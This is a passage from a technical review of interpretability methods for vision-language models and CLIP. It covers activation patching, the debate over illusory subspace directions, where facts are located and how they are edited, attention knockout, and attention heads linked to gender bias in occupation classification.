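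More direct evidence against noise comes from a language task whose mechanism researchers had already worked out. GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain heads attend to the right name and copy it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that these heads normally give the right name 0.58 of their attention. When the altered prompt was an ordinary sentence with the roles of the names exchanged, the heads worked as usual and attended to the other name. Replacing the repeated name with noise removed the information but also disrupted the heads that use it, which split their attention, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct them recovered the whole logit difference (104 per cent) when the names were exchanged, but only 49 per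 cent when noise was used.

Natural pairs of photographs of people can differ in more than the concept being studied. Photographs of a happy and an angry face usually show different people, who may also differ in age and gender. Asking the model only about the emotion helps, because a component then scores highly only if it changes that answer. But a component that represents gender could still change the answer if the model associates anger with men. Editing a picture can keep the person the same, though image generators sometimes introduce flaws such as extra fingers.

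The two pictures also need the same layout if the researcher wants to copy individual image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 produces the same number of image tokens for every picture, so each position has a counterpart. But if the nurse stands further to the left in the second picture, copying the token that covers her face may overwrite one that covers the wall.

Golovanesky and colleagues looked for attention heads with unusually large effects in every task. In BLIP, one such head in layer 3 linked the names of objects to the right parts of the picture and, for faces, linked the emotion to the mouth. The seven such heads in LLaVA mainly reduced attention to a few uninformative image patches that otherwise get very high weights. A head that matters equally for puppies, building styles and angry faces is important to the model, but it is a poor candidate for where the model processes emotion in particular.

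### Choices that change the result

Vig and colleagues put altered activations into the original run, while Meng and colleagues restored clean activations in the altered run. The two procedures can give opposite results. Suppose heads A and B both carry the nurse's gender to the last token and either is enough. Restoring A in the altered run recovers 100 per cent of the effect, but corrupting A in the clean run has no effect. If the model needs both heads, restoring A alone recovers nothing, but corrupting it removes the whole effect. In the worked example, restoring the component recovers 70 per cent of the total effect, and corrupting it (which lowers the difference from 2.0 to 0.2) removes 60 per cent. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoration and left the comparison to future work. Running both tests takes little extra compute and helps to distinguish components that back each other up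 from components that the model needs together.

Researchers often copy several neighbouring layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did for feed-forward blocks. On a similar set of facts, Zhang and Nanda found only a weak peak around layer 15 of GPT-2 XL when they restored single layers. Restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. This may be because a window keeps altered information out of all its layers, or because some of its layers only work together. In either case, a peak for a window centred on layer 15 may not hold for that layer alone.

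The result also depends on the output measure. If "she" and "he" are the only possible words, the logit differences of 2.0, −1.0 and 1.1 correspond to probabilities for "she" of 88, 27 and 75 per cent. The same swap then recovers 79 per cent when measured in probability, instead of 70. More seriously, measuring probability can miss components that lower the score of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda give the example of such a head in GPT-2 small. In the altered run, the correct name already had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring the head could not lower it by more than 0.03, and its effect of −0.022 fell within the ordinary spread. The logit difference has no such floor and did detect the head. It is also unaffected by components that raise the scores of both names equally.

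Finally, the result depends on which part of the input differs between the two runs. When Zhang and Nanda altered only the second mention of "John", they usually found one of the three heads that copy the right name. When they altered both names at their first mention, almost every variant of the method found all three. Likewise, swapping activations between photographs that differ in the nurse's face would trace a different path through the model to the same pronoun than swapping between photographs that differ in the scrubs.

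### Swapping a single direction

A component usually carries much besides gender, so a researcher may want to copy only the part of its activation that lies along one direction v of length 1:

h ← h + [(h′ − h) · v] v

where h′ is the activation from the other run. Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. As *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes it, the method rotates the activation space and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until swaps along the chosen dimensions change the output as predicted. Because the search rewards success, it may find a direction that changes the answer by a route the model never normally takes.

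Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They consider a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then computes its output as

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals x, which reaches it through h₃. The first value, h₁, varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second, h₂, could affect the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant.

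For x = 1 the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Copying along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the output alone doesn't distinguish v from h₃. However, the swap along v produces this output by taking the difference between the inputs from h₁ and writing part of it into h₂, which activates a path that no input would activate.

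They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with John and Mary. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name and how often the answer changed to the wrong name. A reduction of 100 per cent means the preference fell to zero.

| What they copied, at layer 8 | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
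| One trained direction in them | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The corresponding part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole block's activations did not reduce the preference, but copying one direction within the block removed almost half of it. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues dropped the part of the direction in the nullspace of the block's output matrix, where activations cannot affect anything later. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. They regard this direction as a genuine representation of the order of the names, which they confirmed with further experiments.

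In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of distributed alignment search, argue that such directions reflect how networks distribute information and that it is a mistake to call them illusions. Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a good direction can have a part in the nullspace. They apply the test to h₃ in the small network. Without its nullspace part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct.

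This result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define swaps for directions of length 1. If (0, 0.4, 0.2) is scaled to that length, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. (Wu and colleagues write that scaling would strengthen their objection, but this calculation shows that it weakens it.) The illusory direction also passes, because what remains of it points the same way as what remains of h₃. The small network therefore can't show that the test separates good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues also note that rotating the network's hidden values would exchange the roles of the two directions.

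Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues disagree about what counts as finding relevant structure in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues consider the swap a failure because it changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, whereas their own studies have reached about 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a task, so a component matters if swapping it removes almost half of the preference, even if that swap alone seldom changes the answer.

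The whole-block result is the most useful part of the exchange for someone who wants to know whether a model uses gender in its ordinary answers. If a trained direction turns "she" into "he" but copying the entire component does nothing, the direction can be used to change the model's answer, but this is weak evidence that the model relies on it for a normal photograph. Makelov and colleagues discuss one exception, in which a component might contain two real signals that cancel each other out. They consider it implausible that this would happen in as many layers as their results would require.

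### What the component carries

Suppose the nurse's face is now hidden, and the second picture shows a mechanic in overalls whose face is also hidden. The model writes "she" for the nurse and "he" for the mechanic. Copying the image-token activations after layer 8 from the nurse's run into the mechanic's run recovers 97 per cent of the logit difference. Those tokens carry a difference between the pictures that affects the pronoun, but it may be only the difference between scrubs and overalls. The weights that connect scrubs with "she" could be before or after that point in the model.

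Freezing later feed-forward blocks, as Meng and colleagues did, would test whether the recovery depends on them. If the recovery disappears when the blocks in layers 9 to 16 keep their altered outputs, it requires at least one of those blocks, though that block may only be passing on an association stored in earlier weights. Meng and colleagues tested storage in weights separately, by changing the weights.

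A swap also cannot detect anything the two runs have in common. If a block makes "she" more likely whenever the picture shows a hospital, and both pictures show one, its output is the same in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and the block scores zero. Detecting its effect would require two pictures with different settings, such as a hospital and a garage.

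## Where do multimodal models keep facts and object attributes?

Most attempts to locate knowledge in VLMs have studied landmarks, film directors, animals and the colours of objects. Their results provide a baseline for findings about gender or age, because a pattern that also appears for landmarks or animals is not specific to people.

Studies of text-only models have found facts in fairly consistent locations. Meng and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL had their largest effect at the last token of the subject, well before the end of the network. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the procedure on four language models, including two (LLaDA and Dream) in which each word can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. All four had an early-to-middle site at the subject's last token, mainly in feed-forward blocks, and a late site at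 the answer's position, mainly in attention. Researchers disagree about whether VLMs have the early site.

### Tracing a fact from a photograph

Basu and colleagues treat a question as a set of constraints that a correct answer must satisfy. In "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006", "this director" is a visual constraint because it refers to someone in the picture, and "2006" is a textual constraint. They collected 9,700 questions with only a visual constraint and 650 with both kinds. GPT-4 marked most of the constraints, and the researchers checked them.

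The researchers first tried the usual method of adding noise, applying it to all the image tokens and the words of the visual constraint. Restoring activations did not recover the answer, even ten layers at a time, so they changed the words of the question instead. For a photograph of the Space Needle, the clean question is "Which city is this building located in?", and the altered question replaces "this building" with "Taj Mahal". The photograph stays in the prompt, but the question can now be answered without it, and "Seattle" becomes improbable. The researchers then copied the outputs of feed-forward or attention blocks from the clean run and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

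In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, restoring the feed-forward blocks in layers 1 to 4 had strong effects, even one layer at a time. Restoring early attention blocks had weaker effects. When the researchers put text versions of the same questions to Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, the effect was in layers 4 to 7 and appeared only when they restored five layers together. A second VLM, built on the small language model Phi-2, gave results similar to LLaVA's. For questions with both kinds of constraint, the effects at the textual constraint extended over early and middle layers and appeared only when the researchers restored at least six layers together.

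Basu and colleagues conclude that VLMs retrieve facts from earlier layers than language models do, and that VLMs use less of their stored knowledge for a question with one visual constraint. They base the second conclusion on the number of layers they had to restore together, an indirect measure that could also depend on how badly the altered words disrupt the run.

Changing only the words also limits what the trace can find. LLaVA's image tokens come before the question, so they are identical in both runs and copying them changes nothing. If LLaVA recognises the Space Needle at the image tokens, the trace can't detect it, and "early" here means early at the words "this building". Also, only one of the two questions refers to the picture, so a block that makes the model use the picture could score as highly as one that supplies "Seattle".

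### Two later traces

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each swap from gradients instead of running the model again. In language models, it found the two usual sites. In every LLaVA-style model it tested, only the site at the last token, in the middle-to-late layers, was active. The paper hypothesizes that the language model inside LLaVA can use its early feed-forward blocks to recall facts about something named in text, but not about something in a picture.

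*Where Identity Lives* (2026) traced people's identities, given as either a name in a text question or a face in a photograph. The feed-forward effects peaked at the name's tokens in layers 0 to 5 for names, and at the image tokens in layers 7 to 12 for faces. The paper suggests that a name takes effect early through its spelling, while the model has to combine information from several image tokens before it can identify a face.

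These results are hard to reconcile. Basu and colleagues found that questions about pictures depend on earlier feed-forward blocks than text questions do, *Where Identity Lives* found that they depend on later ones, and *Too Late to Recall* found no early site for them. Part of the difference may come from the tokens each method can test. But if LLaVA needs about seven layers to recognise something at the image tokens, the words "this building" could hardly have picked up the building's identity by layer 4. Landmarks may be easier to recognise than faces, or the blocks in layers 1 to 4 may do something other than recall the fact. Using all three kinds of alteration on one model, with the same questions, would help to settle this.

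The papers' findings on attention agree more closely. *Where Identity Lives* found that attention's effect peaked at the final token in middle-to-late layers. Basu and colleagues measured how much each token's vector contributes to another's through attention, and found that "this building" contributed most to the last token in layers 16 and 17. These contributions were larger when the answer was correct, but they predicted correctness less well (area under the ROC curve of 0.63) than the model's confidence did (0.76).

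### Editing the early layers

Since tracing alone can't show that a layer stores a fact, Basu and colleagues also changed the weights. Their method, MultEdit, treats the second matrix W of a feed-forward block as a memory. The key k is the matrix's input at the last token of the visual constraint, and the value is its output there. The method searches for an output z that makes the correct answer likely, and then chooses new weights W′ to minimise

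‖W′k − z‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term brings the output close to z and the second keeps the weights close to their old values. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

W′ = W + (z − Wk)kᵀ / (λ + ‖k‖²)

The output for a different input k₂ therefore changes by (z − Wk)(k · k₂) / (λ + ‖k‖²). This is nearly the full change for a paraphrase with a key similar to k, and zero for an input at right angles to k.

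On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, editing one early layer raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82. The probability reached 0.76 for paraphrased questions and 0.83 for facts about rare landmarks, while accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5 per cent. Editing layer 2 worked best, but editing middle and later layers also partly worked. Because the model had got these questions wrong, the edits show that an early layer can hold a new fact, but not that the model keeps its other facts there.

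Earlier work, including *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu et al., 2023), applied causal tracing and this kind of edit to models that generate images from text. In a generator, the words are the input, and the researcher has to judge from the picture whether an attribute has returned. The layers that matter for drawing the Space Needle need not correspond to those that matter for recognising it. Layer numbers also don't carry over from older generators, which are built around convolutional networks, to newer ones built from transformers.

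### Blocking attention between tokens

Activation replacement measures what a component contributes, but it doesn't directly show which tokens the information came from. Attention knockout tests this by cutting the connections between chosen tokens. A head computes its attention weights as

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)

where Q and K are matrices computed from the token vectors, d is the size of the head, and M is normally −∞ wherever a token would draw on a later one. Setting M to −∞ for other pairs as well reduces their weights to zero. The remaining weights still have to add up to one. If a word gives 0.6 of its attention to the image, 0.3 to earlier words and 0.1 to itself, cutting off the image changes this to 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Knockout thus also amplifies whatever remains.

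In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) applied this method to four LLaVA models. They used six types of question about photographs, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and kept only the questions the model answered correctly. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the answer's probability.

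In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the flow of information from the image to the question's tokens had the largest effect in layers 0 to 4, where it lowered the probability by about 60 per cent on average. There was a second drop around layer 10, averaging 21 per cent for four of the six question types. Zhang and colleagues then separated the patches that contain the relevant objects from the rest. Blocking the other patches accounted for most of the first drop, and blocking the relevant ones for most of the second. They infer that the question's tokens first receive general information about the scene and later the details relevant to the question. However, each intervention covered a window of nine layers, so a drop centred on layer 10 could come from anywhere between layers 6 and 14.

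Preventing the last token from drawing on the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30 per cent, mostly in the middle layers. Preventing it from drawing directly on the image had little effect. Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the vectors at intermediate layers. At the last token, the answer became probable around the middle of the network, first in lower case. The capital letter appeared only in later layers, which fits Yu and Lee's finding that LLaVA-1.5 formats its answer late.

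Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found a more direct route, in which the last token takes some information straight from the image. They put 100 questions, such as "What is on the bed?", to LLaVA-1.5. Preventing the last token from drawing on the object's image tokens and their neighbours lowered performance by 18 per cent when they blocked layers 15 to 24, and by 33 per cent when they blocked all layers, so most answers stayed correct without this route. The type of question may explain part of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types list the possible answers, so the question already contains the right word. The one type for which they found a slight direct flow does not list the answers.

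Basu and colleagues found that the visual constraint draws mostly on the last 36 or so of LLaVA's 576 image tokens, and suspected that these tokens summarise the picture. Neo and colleagues also tested this idea by preventing the last row of 24 image tokens from attending to the others, and performance did not change. So the language model does not need to build a summary there for these questions. But the image encoder may have already built one, since each of its patches can attend to every other, and blocking attention in the language model would not remove it.

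### An object's own image tokens

The clearest result about position comes from replacing image tokens before they enter the language model. Neo and colleagues selected 4,318 simple photographs, each with one small target object that the model named correctly but no longer named once they covered it with noise. They replaced some image tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 other pictures. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's correct identifications that became wrong when the model was asked to describe the picture, to say whether it contained the object, or to answer an open question (on a separate set of 100 images).

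| Tokens they replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own tokens | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| The same and those next to them | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Tokens with the most influence, judged by gradients | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tokens with unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

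The last row tests the idea that a few background tokens with very long vectors, known as register tokens, hold information about the whole picture. LLaVA mostly worked without them. Information about an object was concentrated around its position but also extended to neighbouring tokens. Masking only the patches covering a nurse's face might therefore leave much of the information about the face in place.

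The logit lens gave a similar impression. In late layers, image tokens on a patterned sweater decoded to pieces of words such as "diam", presumably for "diamond". However, in a picture of apples, some background tokens decoded to numbers that seemed to count the apples. Replacing those tokens hardly changed the description, and some of the numbers still appeared afterwards. Neo and colleagues suspect the numbers are by-products of the language model's processing.

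The question can affect the image tokens only if it comes before the picture. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the text before the picture in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Most of their pictures contained two or three coloured shapes. Using pictures without text, they computed a direction for each colour and shape by taking the average activation of objects with that attribute and subtracting the average over all objects. They then measured how far an object's tokens lay along the directions for its own colour and shape.

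With a prompt to focus on shape, the component for the object's shape grew more than the one for its colour, and a prompt about colour had the opposite effect. For a question about what was to the left of a blue square, later layers strengthened the components for both the colour and the shape of the object there. The components for colours and shapes absent from the picture changed comparatively little.

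To test whether this affects the answer, Song and colleagues froze the object's tokens from a chosen layer onwards. The model's margin for the correct colour over the other object's colour shrank, even when they froze the tokens only in the final layers. However, freezing stops every further change to those tokens, so this result does not show that the strengthening of colour in particular affects the answer.

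They also found a direction that marks an object as one the question is about. Adding it to or subtracting it from an object's tokens changed the answer as intended for about 60 per cent of counting questions and nearly all yes-or-no and spatial questions. For example, adding it to a blue cross could make the model count two green shapes instead of one. The direction also worked on photographs.

### Searching for single neurons

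A neuron in a feed-forward block is one of the numbers between its two matrices. It adds a fixed output vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation o. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, scored each neuron's contribution to a word t by

s = o · (w · u_t)

where o is the activation at the last token and u_t is again the model's scoring vector for t. In LLaVA and InstructBLIP, most of the neurons with the highest scores were in the higher layers. For a picture of a church, the top neuron in LLaVA was in layer 31, and its output vector favoured "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". The score counts only a neuron's direct contribution to the word. If an early neuron helps the model recognise the church but acts through later layers, it may score close to zero.

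When Pan and colleagues added noise to the output vectors of the top five neurons for "leaves" or "sky", that word disappeared from LLaVA's caption. Doing the same for "tree" or "branches" produced gibberish, while adding noise to five random neurons changed nothing. They also edited the output vectors to favour one word over another. After they used one photograph to change "bird" to "cat", LLaVA wrote "cat" for other birds too, and its caption for a river without birds stayed the same.

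They report these edits as examples, without success rates. In one example, both models had described a white cat sleeping in a tree, and after an edit from "cat" to "clock", InstructBLIP wrote "a white clock sleeping in a tree". The rest of the caption still fits a cat, so the edit seems to have changed the word and left most of what the model had recognised in place. If a similar edit made a model write "he" instead of "she", the model might still treat the person as a woman in the rest of its answer.

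Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, looked for neurons at the image tokens instead. They edited an object, such as a bear, out of an image and kept the neurons whose activation was much higher for the original. From these they selected the neurons with a large enough effect on the word "bear", measured as activation multiplied by gradient. They compared this method with Pan and colleagues' score and with an earlier gradient-based score by Schwettmann and colleagues, choosing the same number of neurons with each. All three searches used MiniGPT-4, a VLM built on Llama 2.

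| Method | Where most neurons were | Target object missing from caption (%) | Other objects still named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | Earlier layers | 74.6 | 37.4 |
| Pan and colleagues | Final layer | 37.2 | 73.5 |
| Sato and Takagi | Middle to later layers | 77.1 | 69.6 |

The last two columns show what happened after Sato and Takagi added noise to the chosen neurons' activations. Their method has the best balance, but the test favours it because they added the noise only at the image tokens, whereas Pan and colleagues designed their score for the last token. The noise was also extreme, with standard deviations of 40, 80 and 120, while in the examples they list, a neuron passed the first filter if removing the object changed its activation by between 0.8 and 2.5. With noise in Sato and Takagi's neurons, the caption described the bear as a "large, dark-haired man"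 on a rocky outcrop, and with noise in Schwettmann and colleagues' neurons, it became a long string of the letter R.

### What "early", "middle" and "late" refer to

The table lists the main results by the component and token to which they apply.

| Study | Component | Token | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Feed-forward output | Words that refer to the image | 1–4 of 32 |
| *Where Identity Lives* | Feed-forward output | Image tokens (faces) | 7–12 |
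| Zhang and colleagues | Attention to the image | Words of the question | 0–4 and around 10, of 40 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attention to the question | Last token | Middle layers of 40 |
| Neo and colleagues | Attention to the object | Last token | 15–24 of 32 |
| Pan and colleagues | Neurons, by direct contribution | Last token | Higher layers |
| Sato and Takagi | Neurons, by change and gradient | Image tokens | Middle to later layers |

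The attention results are broadly consistent. Information from the image reaches the words of the question in roughly the first third of the language model, and the information needed for the answer reaches the last token from the middle layers onwards. The feed-forward results are much less consistent. In MiniGPT-4, changing only the scoring method shifted the selected neurons from the earlier layers to the final one.

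Labels such as "early" and "middle" can mislead even when researchers measure the same component. Basu and colleagues contrast LLaVA's "early" layers with a text-only result in layers 4 to 7 of 32, within the first quarter of the network. Meng and colleagues' peak at layer 15 is almost a third of the way through GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Yet both papers count as evidence that language models recall facts in their middle layers.

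The attention results are the more useful baseline for gender. If a study found that information about a person's apparent gender reaches the last token in layers 15 to 24 of LLaVA-1.5, this would not be evidence that the model has a special place for gender, because information about an object on a bed takes much the same path.

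## Which parts of CLIP's image encoder carry gender, age and other social concepts?

CLIP's image encoder is easier to analyze than a generative VLM because its output shares an embedding space with captions. Researchers can therefore compare each component's contribution to that output with captions. If an attention head's contribution is close to "a photo of a woman" for some pictures and "a photo of a man" for others, the head may carry information about gender.

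The first searches looked at single neurons. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in different forms, such as a photo of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The paper describes families of such neurons for particular people, emotions and regions of the world. It identifies the neurons mostly from the images that activate them, which shows what they respond to but not how much CLIP's output depends on them. It also studies versions of CLIP built on convolutional networks, so these neurons have no direct counterpart among a transformer's attention heads.

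### The image vector as a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the output of CLIP's transformer encoders into the contributions of individual heads. Besides the image patches, these encoders process one extra token, the class token. A matrix P projects its final vector into the space that images share with captions. The residual stream is a sum and P is linear, so the image vector M is also a sum:

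M = P·h₀ + Σ P·Attnₗ + Σ P·MLPₗ

Here h₀ is the class token's initial vector, and the other two terms add up the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks at the class token over all layers l. Each attention term splits further into heads. The contribution of head h in layer l is

c(l, h) = Σᵢ P · αᵢ W zᵢ

where zᵢ is the vector of token i at the start of the layer, αᵢ is the attention weight that the class token gives it, and W is the head's own matrix. (The encoder also normalises the class token before the projection, which the researchers handle by absorbing the scaling into P.)

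Suppose the picture shows a female doctor, and d is the vector for "nurse" minus the vector for "doctor". CLIP chooses "nurse" if M · d is positive. Suppose also that one head contributes 0.05 to M · d and everything else contributes −0.02. The total is 0.03, so CLIP chooses "nurse". If the researcher replaces the head's contribution with its average over many pictures, say 0.01, the total becomes −0.01 and CLIP chooses "doctor".

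Gandelsman and colleagues used this kind of replacement, called mean ablation, to find which terms matter. Much of their work is on ViT-L-14, an encoder with 24 layers of 16 heads. Replacing all its feed-forward terms lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent. Replacing the attention terms of all but the last four layers also had little effect, so they concentrated on the 64 heads in those four layers, numbered 20 to 23 (counting from 0).

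These tests measure only direct effects, because they change a component's own term in the sum while later layers still receive its original output. Like Pan and colleagues' neuron scores, they miss any effect a component has through later layers.

### TextSpan

To find out what a head contributes, Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with a pool of 3,498 image descriptions, which they produced with ChatGPT, and works as follows:

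1. Compute the head's contribution for many pictures, and take the dot product of each contribution with each description's vector.
2. Choose the description whose dot product varies most from picture to picture.
3. Remove that description's direction from the contributions and from the other descriptions, then repeat.

Some heads get very consistent labels. The first five descriptions for L22H8 (head 8 in layer 22) all refer to photographs of letters, and those for L22H1 all refer to shapes. The head with the clearest gender label is L21H2, whose list begins with "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". The list continues with "Energetic children", "An image with dogs" and "A picture of a baby", so the head may respond to living things more generally. In a diverse set of pictures, a head's similarity to "a photo of a woman" could vary a lot just because only some of the pictures contain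 people.

The labels can still help change what CLIP does. Gandelsman and colleagues tested them on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often classifies a land bird as a waterbird when the background is water. When they ablated the heads with location labels in ViT-L-14, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. Ablating the best of five random sets of ten heads gave 57.7 per cent. In the larger ViT-H-14, however, accuracy on the worst combination rose only from 37.2 to 43.3 per cent, and accuracy for waterbirds on water fell from 69.8 to 62.3 per cent.

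### Doctors whom CLIP classifies as nurses

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to gender and age. They used a ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion image-text pairs, and had it assign an occupation to each of 25,416 FACET pictures. They left out ten of FACET's 52 classes because they attracted many wrong predictions, including "student" and "patient". The model was right for 64.3 per cent of the pictures in the remaining 42 classes. In 19 of these classes, its predictions differed significantly between people annotators had labelled as women and those labelled as men.

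The model classified 78.2 per cent of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4 per cent of the male doctors.

To find heads that might be responsible, Yasser and colleagues represented each occupation and each demographic group by the average vector of five short texts. For "female" these were "Female person", "Woman", "Feminine face", "Female individual" and "She". For every head and occupation, they averaged the head's contribution over all pictures of that occupation and compared the result with these text vectors. A head became a candidate if, for at least one occupation, it passed two thresholds:

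- Its similarity to one demographic group exceeded its similarity to the next closest group by a minimum amount (ignoring signs).
- Its similarity to the occupation was not negligible.

They tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds, ablated all the heads that passed each pair, and kept the pair that reduced the gender gap most without lowering accuracy. This left four heads for gender: L21H2, L21H10, L22H14 and L23H4.

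They measured the gap with Cramér's V, which is 0 when predictions are unrelated to gender and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. For two groups,

V = √(χ² / N)

where N is the number of pictures and χ² adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all combinations of gender and predicted occupation. The expected counts are those that would result if gender made no difference. Of the 180 male doctors, the model classified 67 as doctors, 71 as nurses and 42 as something else. Of the 179 female doctors, it classified 24, 140 and 15 in the same way. If gender made no difference, it would have classified about 46 men and 45 women as doctors. With these three columns, χ² is about 55.7 and V is 0.394, close to the published 0.399, which keeps all the predicted occupations separate.

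The table shows what happened to the doctors when Yasser and colleagues ablated the heads. The last four columns are percentages.

| Ablated heads | V | Women: doctor | Women: nurse | Men: doctor | Men: nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 13.4 | 78.2 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 26.3 | 60.9 | 38.3 | 37.8 |
| L21H2 | 0.355 | 14.0 | 74.3 | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| L21H10 | 0.356 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 37.8 | 38.9 |
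| L22H14 | 0.402 | 13.4 | 78.8 | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| All four | 0.212 | 29.6 | 55.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |

Ablating all four heads nearly halved V, and ablating L23H4 alone produced most of the change. Yasser and colleagues put its share at 87 per cent, but this isn't strictly a share, because the heads' separate effects add up to more than their joint effect (0.246 against 0.187). Of the 41 women whom the model no longer classified as nurses, a net 29 were now classified correctly.

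Ablating L22H14 had no useful effect on doctors. This fits the labels that Gandelsman and colleagues found for a head with the same number in a ViT-L-14 also trained on LAION-2B, the first two of which are "A silver color" and "Play of light and shadow". Ablating L21H2, which has a much clearer gender label, had only a small effect, possibly because the ablation leaves the input to later layers unchanged. If heads in layers 22 and 23 use gender information from L21H2's output, the test doesn't measure that part of its influence.

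Over all 42 occupations, the effect was much smaller.

| | Accuracy (%) | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 64.30 | 0.381 |
| The four gender heads | 64.72 | 0.362 |
| Four random heads from the same layers (average of ten runs) | 64.16 ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |

### Women moved further than men

The ablation greatly changed the predictions for female doctors but hardly changed those for male doctors. This may be because it replaces a head's contribution with its average. Suppose a head contributes 1 for women and −1 for men, and 80 per cent of the people are men. The average is −0.6, so the ablation shifts the head's contribution by 1.6 for each woman but only 0.4 for each man. In effect, it makes the classifier's input for women more like its input for men.

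Other occupations show the same pattern. Accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points for doctors but fell by 5.4 for nurses, and the model classified more pictures of nurses as doctors. Among craftsmen, the share of women classified correctly rose from 31.6 to 41.1 per cent, while the share of men fell from 41.5 to 38.6. There were 158 women and 598 men, so the model classified about 15 more women and 17 fewer men correctly. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 19 occupations with a significant gender gap, fell in seven and stayed the same in one.

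Yasser and colleagues present ablation as a diagnostic test and warn that using it to correct bias can leave a model biased in a different direction.

### How much of the association is in these heads?

The overall value of V fell by only 5 per cent, but it isn't clear what that value measures. Yasser and colleagues chose thresholds using the average V of the occupations with significant gaps. That average can't be 0.381, because the five largest values are 0.450, 0.399, 0.298, 0.279 and 0.255. Even if the other 14 were all 0.255, the average would be 0.28.

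The figure may instead come from pooling all the pictures, in which case it includes real gender differences between the occupations in FACET. If 80 of 100 nurses and 20 of 100 mechanics were women, even a perfect classifier would have a pooled V of 0.6, because it would correctly classify more women as nurses and more men as mechanics. Part of the remaining 95 per cent may therefore reflect correct answers. The figures for doctors and craftsmen avoid this problem because they compare women and men with the same job, but these two occupations had some of the largest gaps to begin with.

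Another weakness is that the study tuned its thresholds on V, the same measure it reports. Yasser and colleagues reply that the search chose thresholds rather than heads, but the thresholds determine which heads pass. The random control is a better defence. Ablating the four heads reduced V by more than nine times the standard deviation of the random sets, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The size of the effect may still be an overestimate, because only the four heads came from a search through 2,400 settings. Choosing the thresholds on half the pictures and measuring V on the other half would give a fairer estimate. The last four layers have only 64 heads, so it would also take little compute to ablate each one separately and check whether the text-based ranking had missed any that affect V.

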